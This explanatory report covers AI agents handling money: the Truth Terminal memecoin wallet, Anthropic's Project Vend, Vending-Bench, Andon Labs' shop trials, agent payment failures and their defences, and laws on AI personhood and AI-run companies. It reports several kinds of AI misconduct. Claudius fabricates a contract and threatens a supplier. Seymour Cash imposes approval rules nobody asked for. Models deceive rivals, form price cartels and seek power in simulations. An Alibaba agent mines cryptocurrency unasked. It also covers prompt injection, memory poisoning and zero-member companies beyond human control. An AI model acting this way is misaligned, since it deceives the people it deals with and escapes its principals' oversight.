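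Ayrey's control of the money was more direct. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes him as saying that the wallet "is managed by me and will be transferred to a legal entity". The bot could not sign a transaction in October 2024. Many people tried to trick it into sending them money. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. On 23 October the bot posted that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet.

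The blockchain does record some trading. ChainCatcher's *What does Truth Terminal's wallet contain* (2024) found that on 13 October the wallet exchanged 500 million "fake" GOAT, a different token with the same name, for 1.86 million real GOAT. At the end of the month it held 1.93 million real GOAT, so about 96% of that holding came from this exchange. Since the bot could not sign transactions, a person must have made the trade.

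Ayrey had promised by 22 October not to change the wallet's holdings until a transparent governance system was in place. Yet ChainCatcher reports that around 24 October the wallet was used to buy two more memecoins, Baxter and GOATGOSPEL, for 2 SOL each. The purchases were small, but they conflict with the promise, which the donors had no means of enforcing.

Much of the coverage missed this. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Truth Terminal "autonomously trades crypto" and credited its wealth to strategic investments. The Daily Dot traced the story's spread to a viral post on X, and took the post to mean that an autonomous AI was essentially worth $150 million. That figure was the market value of all the GOAT in existence. The wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $290,000 at that price.

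### The hack and the Truth Collective

On 29 October, the day TEE_HEE launched, someone took over Ayrey's X account. Ayrey later told Dodge that the attacker was a man in Australia who was "rugging" people (promoting a token and then selling out at the buyers' expense) and gambling away the proceeds in online casinos. A thief could do this with access to Ayrey's audience and didn't need the wallet's key.

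The wallet's most valuable holding, 20 million units of Fartcoin, survived. Strangers had sent the wallet these coins, which belong to another memecoin that grew out of the bot's posts. The quantities reported in January 2025 still add up to about 20 million, and by then Ayrey had moved the remaining Fartcoin to a new address.

In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. According to CoinGape (2025), he assembled a council of people to act as the bot's "agents, advocates, and training data". ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* also mentions a financial committee and describes the foundation as a short-term step toward making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity.

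An organisation called the Truth Collective holds the assets. Orb's *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History*, a page on a website for looking up Solana transactions, labels the organisation's address as a multi-signature wallet. This could prevent Ayrey, or a thief with his key, from emptying the wallet alone. The protection depends on who holds the other keys, and an address does not show whether one person holds several of them.

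### Adding up the fortune

Published valuations of Truth Terminal's wealth range from about $500,000 to $66 million, mainly because prices moved quickly and some valuations included tokens that hardly anyone traded.

| Date | Quoted value | What it consisted of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $656,000 | $635,000 in GOAT, little else | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | $1 million | The same GOAT, at 52 cents each | Lazar |
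| 24 October 2024 | $9.4 million | $1.4 million in GOAT, $8 million in other tokens | Unchained |
| 25 October 2024 | About $22.5 million | $10.8 million in "fake" GOAT, $5.8 million in PlanetAI, $1.4 million in GOAT, the rest in other tokens | ChainCatcher |
| January 2025 | $43 million | More than $25 million in BORI, $7.4 million in Fartcoin, the rest in other tokens | Vasileva |

The figure of "more than $500,000" in Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* fits the start of this series. GOAT's market value was then just under $300 million, which made 1.93 million tokens worth about $580,000. The apparent doubling between 24 and 25 October probably comes from the "fake" GOAT, without which the 25 October total would be about $11.7 million.

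The January total comes from *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). The BBC has given peaks of $50 million and $66 million. Fartcoin accounts for most of the $50 million. Its market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025, or about $2.40 for each of its roughly one billion tokens. At that price, the wallet's 20 million tokens, worth $40,000 when they arrived, would have been worth about $48 million. The other $16 million or so in the higher figure could easily be thinly traded tokens, since BORI alone had a quoted value of more than $25 million that month.

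GOAT, the token that made headlines, made up nearly all of the wallet's value in mid-October 2024 but only a small part of it later. Even at GOAT's peak price of about $1.30, the wallet's 1.93 million tokens were worth only about $2.5 million.

### What a sale would bring

Each of these totals is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which may come from a trade of a few hundred dollars. Nobody has offered to buy the whole holding at that price.

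Memecoins usually trade through a pool, a smart contract that holds a reserve of the token and a reserve of some other currency and swaps one for the other. In the simplest design, the contract keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Suppose it holds T tokens and S dollars, so that the quoted price is S / T. If someone sells it d tokens, it then has T + d tokens, and its dollars must fall to S × T / (T + d) to keep the product the same. The seller receives the difference:

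proceeds = S × d / (T + d)

If a pool holds 10 million tokens and $5 million, the price is 50 cents per token. Someone who holds another 10 million tokens has $5 million worth at that price, but selling them all to the pool would bring in only $2.5 million, before fees. The pool would then hold 20 million tokens and $2.5 million, so the price would have fallen to 12.5 cents.

Selling in small portions raises more money only if other people buy tokens between the sales. Otherwise, the tenth sale of a million tokens starts at the price left by the first nine, and the total is still $2.5 million.

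A seller can collect T / (T + d) of the quoted value, where T is the number of tokens already in the pool and d is the number being sold. To get 90%, the seller needs a pool that holds nine times as many tokens as they want to sell. Truth Terminal's holding of a token was often large compared with the pool's, because promoters had sent it much of the token's supply.

PlanetAI is the clearest case. The wallet held 791.5 million PlanetAI tokens, about 80% of the supply, with a quoted value of $5.8 million. Even if the other 195 million or so had all been in a single trading pool, the wallet could have collected only about $1.1 million, or 20% of the quoted value, by selling. The actual amount would have been lower, since ChainCatcher describes PlanetAI's trading as very poor. The real GOAT was much easier to sell because the wallet held only about 0.2% of the supply, and Lazar guessed that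 a sale could bring in a good part of its value.

The gap between the assets' quoted value and what they could actually be sold for also created a tax problem. A tax on $5.8 million of PlanetAI could easily have exceeded what anyone would have paid for it. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets without leaving Ayrey with a large tax bill on their paper value.

### What was sold

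In January 2025, Ayrey arranged the only large sale on record, selling 15 million Fartcoin in a private, over-the-counter deal to avoid crashing the price. The buyer was supposed to hold them for the long term. The sale left about 5.1 million. News of it still unsettled the market, and the price fell 13% in a day.

The $25 million in the headline of *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* (Amaral, 2025) appears to be the market value of the tokens sold. Fartcoin traded at $1.45 after the fall, which implies about $1.67 before it, and 15 million tokens at $1.67 come to $25 million. The buyer may have paid less, since large private buyers usually want a discount. Even at half the market price, the sale would have brought in more than $12 million, far more than Andreessen's grant. Some of Truth Terminal's tokens could therefore be exchanged for substantial sums, even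 if most of those in its wallet could never have sold at their quoted prices.

Soon after the announcement, a large trader swapped about 900,000 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Many observers suspected a connection with Truth Terminal, because Ayrey had said he wanted to increase its GOAT holdings. The amounts support this suspicion but do not prove who made the trade. Adding 3.07 million to the original 1.93 million makes 5 million, or 0.5% of the supply, which is the share Vasileva reports the bot held that month.

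The present value of the holdings is uncertain. The January 2025 total is a poor guide because more than half of it was BORI, and memecoin prices can fall by half in a day. If the Collective still has the 5.1 million Fartcoin and 5 million GOAT it held then, every ten cents in either token's price adds about $500,000 to the quoted total.

### Art, promotion or a sign of things to come

Truth Terminal began as an art project, and Ayrey still describes it that way. He told Dodge that treating the bot with dignity was a way of "culture bombing the future" with stories about how people and AI might get along. According to Blockworks, he said he was not a cryptocurrency person at all. The bot and the religion both existed before there was a token to sell. The artistic aim explains why the bot exists and why Ayrey let it post what it did, but it doesn't explain why strangers sent it money or rule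 out Ayrey getting rich from the project.

A more suspicious view is that a human was using the chatbot to promote tokens. Ayrey disclosed on 21 October that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $875,000 a few days later at 70 cents each. He also decided which posts about GOAT appeared. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something like launching a coin.

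There is also evidence against a planned scheme. Ayrey said that his tokens were gifts, that he had not traded them and that he would not trade on inside knowledge. Nobody has shown that he created GOAT, and the people who sent him the other tokens had their own reasons to promote them. Ayrey probably did not plan the frenzy, though he helped it along and benefited from it. His good intentions would not have protected buyers, however, because he chose the bot's posts and profited whenever they raised the price.

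The episode could also be early evidence that an AI persona can attract resources. Andreessen's grant supports this, because he made it after bargaining with the bot itself and before GOAT existed. But Helm describes the money as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project. Andreessen's posts then brought the bot much of its attention, and it might have stayed unknown without a famous patron.

The donated tokens are weaker evidence than their quoted value suggests, because promoters send tokens to well-known addresses as advertising, whether the owner is a person or a chatbot. Promoters had already filled the wallet of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, with animal-themed memecoins he had not asked for.

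But buyers did seem to care that Truth Terminal was an AI. When someone wrongly concluded from a spelling mistake that a human was writing its posts, GOAT's price plummeted, then recovered. If traders had wanted only a funny account with a token attached, the author's identity should have mattered much less, so they were paying partly for the story of an AI getting rich.

The bot could do much less than that story suggested. Andreessen had to choose to send bitcoin, an anonymous developer had to create GOAT, and Ayrey had to let the address appear and then sign every trade. In later conversations, Truth Terminal repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, which he or the Collective's key holders already controlled.

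## How agents have handled money in experiments and in use

Truth Terminal never managed the money in its wallet, so its fortune is a poor guide to how an agent would handle a budget. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, studied that question directly by putting Claude in charge of a small shop.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius had to make a profit and was warned in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic published those instructions with a placeholder in place of the starting balance.

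Claudius could search the web for products, keep notes, chat with customers, change prices at the checkout and email its wholesaler. The wholesaler was in fact Andon Labs, whose staff also restocked the refrigerator, so Claudius could not pay an outside supplier by itself. It had more freedom over the money coming in because it set the prices.

Most of its losses came from those decisions. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the metal cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that cost $15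 needed a list price of $20 to break even. Claudius agreed to drop the codes but was offering them again within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

Some of the agent's errors were about basic facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional home address. This did little damage in an office shop, but an agent that invents a contract could also make payments under it.

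Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too quick to grant requests, and expected better instructions and tools to fix many of the mistakes.

### Better tools and a lenient boss

The second phase tested that expectation with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

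Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius had to look up the product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, instead of quoting a low one at once. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, added as chief executive under the name Seymour Cash, helped less. It announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the full price of a sale rather than part of it. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. It also made arithmetic errors, such as a message that put the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

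Staff could still talk both agents into bad deals. An engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. No reasonable spending cap would have caught this, because the sum was small and the problem was the deal's legality. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the rate was below California's minimum wage.

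Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system. According to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

These customers were unusually hostile, and many of them knew how language models fail. Ordinary customers would probably have cost Claudius less. But Andon Labs had similar trouble with its other vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold credit at its happy-hour price, which the company compared to a loan on terrible terms. If a customer pays $8 for $10 of credit, for example, the shop has borrowed $8 and must repay $10 in goods whenever the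 customer likes.

### A simulated year

Real shops are slow and no two are alike, which makes it hard to compare models with them, so Andon Labs built a simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. Its score is the money in its bank account after a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds.

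The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent misses the payment more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

By late September 2026, the highest average scores over five runs were:

| Model | Final balance | Margin given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 | ± $1,181 |
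| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619.37 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047.03 | ± $1,604 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead is clear, but with only five runs per model, the $245 gap between the two Claude models is weak evidence that one is better. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and got good prices by bargaining with suppliers or looking for other ones.

The company also estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra reached about a quarter of that. The best score has risen by roughly $822 a month, and at that rate models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. They may get there sooner, since GPT-6 Astra beat OpenAI's next-best model by about $5,900.

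A simulation also leaves out much of what went wrong in Anthropic's office. Simulated customers do not invent reasons to be given free goods, as the customers there did. High scores are good evidence that a model can keep a business going for a year, but weaker evidence that it should be given a bank account.

### Real rent and real customers

In 2026, Andon Labs gave a bank account to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company's founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, put $100,000 in the account and gave Luna the debit card, according to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*. Luna's task was to turn a profit.

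Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also made mistakes with schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Good Morning America reports that, early on, Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000. Some of that stock could still sell, so the difference is not yet a loss.

The rent is a bigger problem. At about $7,500 a month, it comes to $270,000 over three years and would by itself use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. Luna could have run out of money even if it had bought its stock perfectly. The card limits Luna's spending, but the founders still owe the rent under a lease they signed themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's sales.

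In the company's newest trial, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and web hosting. The agents got no human help and could not contact strangers to find customers. They had to sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

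All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89; it made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have ranked higher. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days, so the result is weak evidence that these models cannot run a business. It does show that an agent can rank high on short-term profit by doing almost nothing, whereas in Vending-Bench an inactive agent loses money to the daily fee.

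Andon Labs ran or helped run every trial described so far, and these 15 businesses operated on a platform it offers for autonomous companies. It reports failures frankly, but independent trials with other tasks and customers would make the evidence much stronger.

### A misdirected tip and a stolen $100,000

Outside experiments, the best-known failures involve cryptocurrency, partly because the transfers are public. These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because correct payments don't make the news and a company that loses money through a bank account may not disclose it.

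Lobstar Wilde, an agent built with OpenClaw, tried to tip someone $100 in SOL. According to Marino and Juels, it instead sent tokens worth $450,000. Reports differ on which token it sent and on how much the recipient made. Marino and Juels also write that the episode raised the price of SOL by 32%. That is hard to believe of one of the most widely traded cryptocurrencies and would fit a thinly traded memecoin much better.

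If the token was a memecoin, the recipient could not have collected $450,000, for the same reason that Truth Terminal's tokens could not have sold at their quoted value. A pool that already held as many tokens as the recipient was selling would have paid only $225,000. The agent's owner lost all the tokens, whatever the recipient got for them.

AIxbt, a popular agent that owned ether, sent about $100,000 of it to an attacker. Marino and Juels call the cause command injection, which means getting a system to treat an attacker's text as an instruction. Usually the attacker puts that text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a public message. AIxbt's maintainer said at the time that the intruder got into the control panel and queued the instructions there. If so, the attack was closer to a break-in, and the agent would have had no reason to doubt the instructions, because they came from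 the same place as its operator's.

The third case, the Alibaba research agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to, involved no payment at all.

### Which controls would have stopped them

These failures have four causes. An agent can be wrong about an amount or about the state of its affairs, someone can manipulate it through text it reads, an intruder can take over its operator's controls, or the agent can acquire resources that nobody requested. The usual controls are a spending cap, a list of approved payees and human approval of each payment, and how well each works depends on the cause.

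| Cause | Example | Cap | Approved payees | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake about amounts or state | Lobstar Wilde | Yes, if it covers every token | Only by blocking tips to strangers | Yes, if the true amount is visible |
| Manipulation through text | Claudius's giveaways | No | No | Only if it covers prices and refunds |
| Compromised controls | AIxbt | Reduces the loss, if set elsewhere | Yes, if set elsewhere | Yes, if given elsewhere |
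| Unrequested acquisition | Alibaba's agent | No | No | No |

Mao and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction, for example by confusing units. A cap enforced outside the agent catches such mistakes well because it applies however the agent arrived at the number. But a cap on SOL alone would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending a different token. The cap has to count every token at its dollar value, and should block any token without a reliable price.

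Payment controls would have helped Claudius little, because it lost money mostly through low prices, refunds and gifts. The shop made no suspicious payments for a spending cap or payee list to block. In the second phase a person checked each purchase, but Cash kept approving refunds. An agent running a shop also needs a minimum price for each item and a limit on what it can give away.

Manipulation can also cause direct theft. A list of approved payees blocks payments to a thief's address, but is less useful when the payee is genuine and the purchase is foolish, as with the newsroom's PlayStation. A person would probably have refused that order if they had seen the item itself and not only the agent's reasons for buying it.

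If a control panel also sets the spending limits, an intruder who reaches it can raise the limits before taking the money. If AIxbt's wallet had enforced a limit of $1,000 a day that nobody could change from the panel, stealing $100,000 would have taken 100 days. Requiring approval on a separate phone would have stopped the first payment.

None of the three controls applies to mining, because the agent receives money instead of spending it. The principal has to restrict what the agent can run and which computers it can contact, and watch for more processing power being used than the task needs. This makes the Alibaba case the most interesting of the four for AI risk, even though the sums were probably small. It is also the only case in which the agent, without an error or an attacker, did something that would have earned money its principal had not asked for.

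### Defences on paper

Mao and colleagues list news articles, social media posts, the names and descriptions of tokens, and messages from other agents as sources of text that can manipulate an agent. An attacker can profit by making an agent buy a token that the attacker already owns. An attacker can also plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it affects decisions in later sessions. This is hard to notice because the agent's behaviour changes gradually. Experiments with networks of agents have shown that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others, which then pass them on.

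The survey is the broadest review of how to protect agents that make payments, drawing on 142 works. It reports no experiments of its own. It compares defences by what they cover and the overhead they add, but gives no success rates.

The simplest defence filters suspicious text before the agent sees it. In finance, a filter may also remove information the agent needs, such as a headline about a crash. A stricter approach ranks instructions, so that nothing in a web page or message can override a rule like "never transfer more than 1 ETH". Ranking becomes difficult when the user's goals interact with the rules.

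Mao and colleagues rate output validation as the most robust single defence. A separate layer checks each proposed transaction against the principal's policy before it goes ahead. This can stop a bad payment whether the agent was tricked, confused or fed false data, but only if the policy covers that kind of payment and an attacker cannot bypass the check. The check also takes time, which matters more to an agent trading in a fast market than to one buying office snacks.

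Another option is to have several AI models check each other's decisions. This costs much more, and it fails if the models share a weakness. In Project Vend, a small real-life example, the agent Cash was supposed to restrain Claudius, but Anthropic found that Cash had many of the same blind spots because both agents ran on the same model. A message that fools one agent may also fool the others, so wallets that need signatures from several agents have this problem too.

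The survey's ranking is plausible, but most of the tests that could confirm it are missing. Mao and colleagues note that two widely used security tests for agents, AgentDojo and ASB, omit attacks specific to finance. Two newer financial tests, TraderBench and CAIA, have more realistic attackers but do not fully cover trust between agents or legal compliance. No one has independently reproduced the results for some newer runtime checks in a setting where payments are irreversible. There are good arguments for output validation, but no reliable figure for how many thefts it prevents.

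The survey concludes that the most damaging attacks often consist of many small steps, such as slightly wrong prices or repeated bad bargains. Each step looks reasonable, so a check on single transactions would approve them all. If an attacker gets an agent to overpay by $5 on 40 purchases a day, the principal loses $6,000 in 30 days. Catching this requires comparing prices over weeks, and the survey describes methods for doing so as immature.

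### Deception in the simulations

In every case except the mining, the agent was trying to do its job or a thief was using it. These cases provide little evidence about agents that hide their goals. The closest evidence comes from Vending-Bench, where some models have deceived others to make money.

Andon Labs reported deceptive and power-seeking behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in the simulation. Opus 4.8 behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instances of the earlier deception and fewer price cartels, in which competitors agree to keep prices high. Opus 4.8 also earned less and is not among the ten best models on the September leaderboard, all of which finished with more than $7,300.

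Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back from this improvement, toward the behaviour of the earlier models. Andon Labs' explanation is that training can reward bad behaviour while models avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they find ways to justify what they do. If that is right, reading an agent's stated reasons is a weak safeguard, because they may sound acceptable to both the agent and the reader.

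Agents show more of this behaviour when they compete. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs but not which models they were, because they had human pseudonyms. Opus 5 came second in that round, although the article that TechFeed summarises has a headline claiming that it colluded with its rivals to win. Its score of $11,182, the highest on the leaderboard at the time, came from the solo version, where it had no rivals.

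Under the simulation's instructions, only an agent's bank balance counts, so an agent that deceives a supplier is pursuing its assigned goal in a way its principal might reject. This is a problem for anyone who gives an agent a budget and a profit target, since price-fixing between real shops is usually illegal. But an agent with a hidden aim has a reason to behave well while the sums are small, and if it does, its records would look the same as an honest agent's.

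## Who owns an agent's assets and who answers for its spending

US law treats an AI agent as software, however independently it acts. The AI agent Luna set the prices and made the sales at a San Francisco shop, but the company behind the shop owns the revenue and owes the bills. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which concludes that an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability. An agent also cannot sue or be sued, so a court has to attribute its actions to a person or a company.

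### Laws on AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) notes that the category already includes corporations, ships and municipalities, so a legislature could add AI systems. US states have so far moved in the other direction.

Idaho was the first state to deny personhood to AI, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) also denies it to animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids any government body to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in its statutes, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). North Dakota's 2023 law is often grouped with these, but Liebman points out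 that it only defines "person" and does not ban AI personhood.

By June 2026, at least nine states had passed or considered such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2, but it appears to have stalled. Its sponsor may bring some of the ideas back, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A planned Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging Utah's law in court.

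Few of these measures mention money, but the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* does. It would bar AI systems from owning any property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and would attribute an AI's assets to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". A different party can be responsible for each. If a shopper uses an agent that a start-up runs on OpenAI's model, the bill does not settle which of the three owns what the agent earns.

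In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea of a legally separate chatbot without needing a statute. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket, and he relied on that advice. According to *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called this "remarkable" and made the airline pay. The case concerned a misleading statement rather than property, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But a company that blamed its purchasing agent for an unpaid bill would make much the same argument.

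### Four assets in one wallet

The agent cannot be the owner, so who owns each asset depends on how the agent got it. Suppose a designer puts $1,000 in a wallet for an agent that sells logos. The agent earns another $400, and an admirer sends it $300 in ether. It also issues its own token and keeps a supply quoted at $5,000 in total.

The $1,000 deposit still belongs to the designer, because giving an agent custody of money does not transfer ownership. If a company holds the wallet's keys, its terms can also affect who owns the money. In 2023 a US bankruptcy judge ruled that deposits in interest-paying accounts at Celsius, a failed cryptocurrency lender, belonged to Celsius, because customers had agreed to terms that transferred ownership.

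The $400 normally belongs to the designer too, because the designer is the seller in each contract. That could change if the agent had used someone else's resources or broken the law. Alibaba would have a strong claim to any coins its research agent mined on the company's computers, and anyone an agent defrauds can try to recover their money from whoever holds it.

Ownership of the admirer's $300 in ether is harder to determine. Under US common law, a gift requires a donor who intends to give, delivery, and a recipient who accepts, and the agent can't be the recipient. A court could treat the ether as a gift to the designer, who controls the wallet, or decide that the gift failed and the admirer still owns it. The admirer's words would matter, because a gift "for your logo business" is easier to treat as the designer's than one "for the AI, not its owner."

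Andreessen's $50,000 grant to Truth Terminal raises the same problem. In *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*, Schmidt stresses that the money went to an AI instead of a human or a company, and concludes that digital actors can own assets. But Ayrey confirmed the payment and controlled the wallet, so the simplest legal reading is that Andreessen funded Ayrey's project after negotiating with its chatbot. The need for acceptance also means Ayrey could have refused ownership of the promoters' tokens.

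The tokens that the agent issued probably belong to the designer, because the designer's software produced them. The designer may also be liable to buyers if the agent promoted the token with false claims. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that US copyright requires a human author. If the agent drew the token's mascot without enough human involvement, the drawing may have no copyright, and anyone could put it on a rival token.

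### Trusts, foundations and companies

Someone who wants money to serve an AI's purposes needs a legal person to hold the money, regardless of who owns the software. In a trust, a trustee owns the assets and must use them for a beneficiary or a stated purpose. Software can't be the trustee because it can't own anything, and it can't be an ordinary beneficiary because it can't go to court to enforce the trust.

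The nearest fit is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiary and instead serves a purpose, such as keeping a chatbot running. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, allows these trusts, usually for up to 21 years. The trust's creator or a court can appoint someone to enforce it. The creator can tell the trustee to consider the chatbot's requests, but the trustee still makes each payment and must refuse any that would break the trust's terms.

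Cryptocurrency projects often use foundations, which are legal persons with a charter and a board but usually no owners. The Cayman Islands lets a foundation company have no members if it has a supervisor to oversee its directors. Ayrey announced a foundation for Truth Terminal, and the Truth Collective now holds the bot's assets. A foundation's board could promise to follow a bot's instructions, but the directors would still give the orders and be responsible for them.

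A company can also tie its decisions to software. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that several states recognise businesses governed through blockchain software. Wyoming, which has done so since 2021, requires that people be able to update the smart contracts and dissolves a company that takes no action for a year. A Virginia proposal (BillTrack50, *VA HB293*, 2026) would create a similar kind of company. Typically the members vote and the code carries out the result, so the members still decide what the company does. A company's rules could instead require it to do whatever an AI decides, but its members could normally change those rules.

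### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that the members could then leave. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common US business form whose members are not normally liable for its debts. Bayern's method has three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
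2. The person writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires the company to act as the software decides and to continue without members.
3. The person gives the company some money and resigns.

The software would still own nothing, but it would control a company that could own property, sign contracts and sue. No member would be left to change the rules, and only courts and regulators could still give the company orders.

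The main obstacle is that LLC laws generally dissolve a company that has no members. Under the model law for US states, this happens after 90 days without one. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace, because it is not on the model law's list of rules that members cannot change. Bayern also suggests having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member.

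Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method could work but saw it as dangerous. He argued that criminals could use such companies, which no court could imprison, and that states competing for company registrations would have little reason to close the loophole. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that LLC law does not support Bayern's reading.

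Scherer's view seems more likely to prevail in court, since judges tend to resist a reading that leaves nobody in charge of a company. Such a company would run into administrative problems even before a court ruled. The US tax agency requires a company to name an individual as its responsible party when it applies for a tax number, and banks want to know who controls an account. A company that held only cryptocurrency could avoid the bank, but it would still need someone to accept legal papers and file its taxes.

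### Delaware's AI company

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, has drafted a law that would let an AI agent manage a company. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) calls this new form of company an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to consider it next year.

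The draft blocks Bayern's method. An AIC must have exactly one member, which can be a person or an ordinary Delaware company or trust. If the member disappears, the AIC dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot override that rule. One AIC also cannot be the member of another. The draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is also its member, but state officials would review each application and could reject that arrangement.

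The member could retrain the agent, replace it or dissolve the company, and would have to run the business itself whenever there was no agent in place. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down. State officials could order an AIC to dissolve if they had reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, that its member was breaking the law.

The programme would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months. During a test, an AIC could trade only with organisations, so it could not run a shop like Luna's for ordinary customers.

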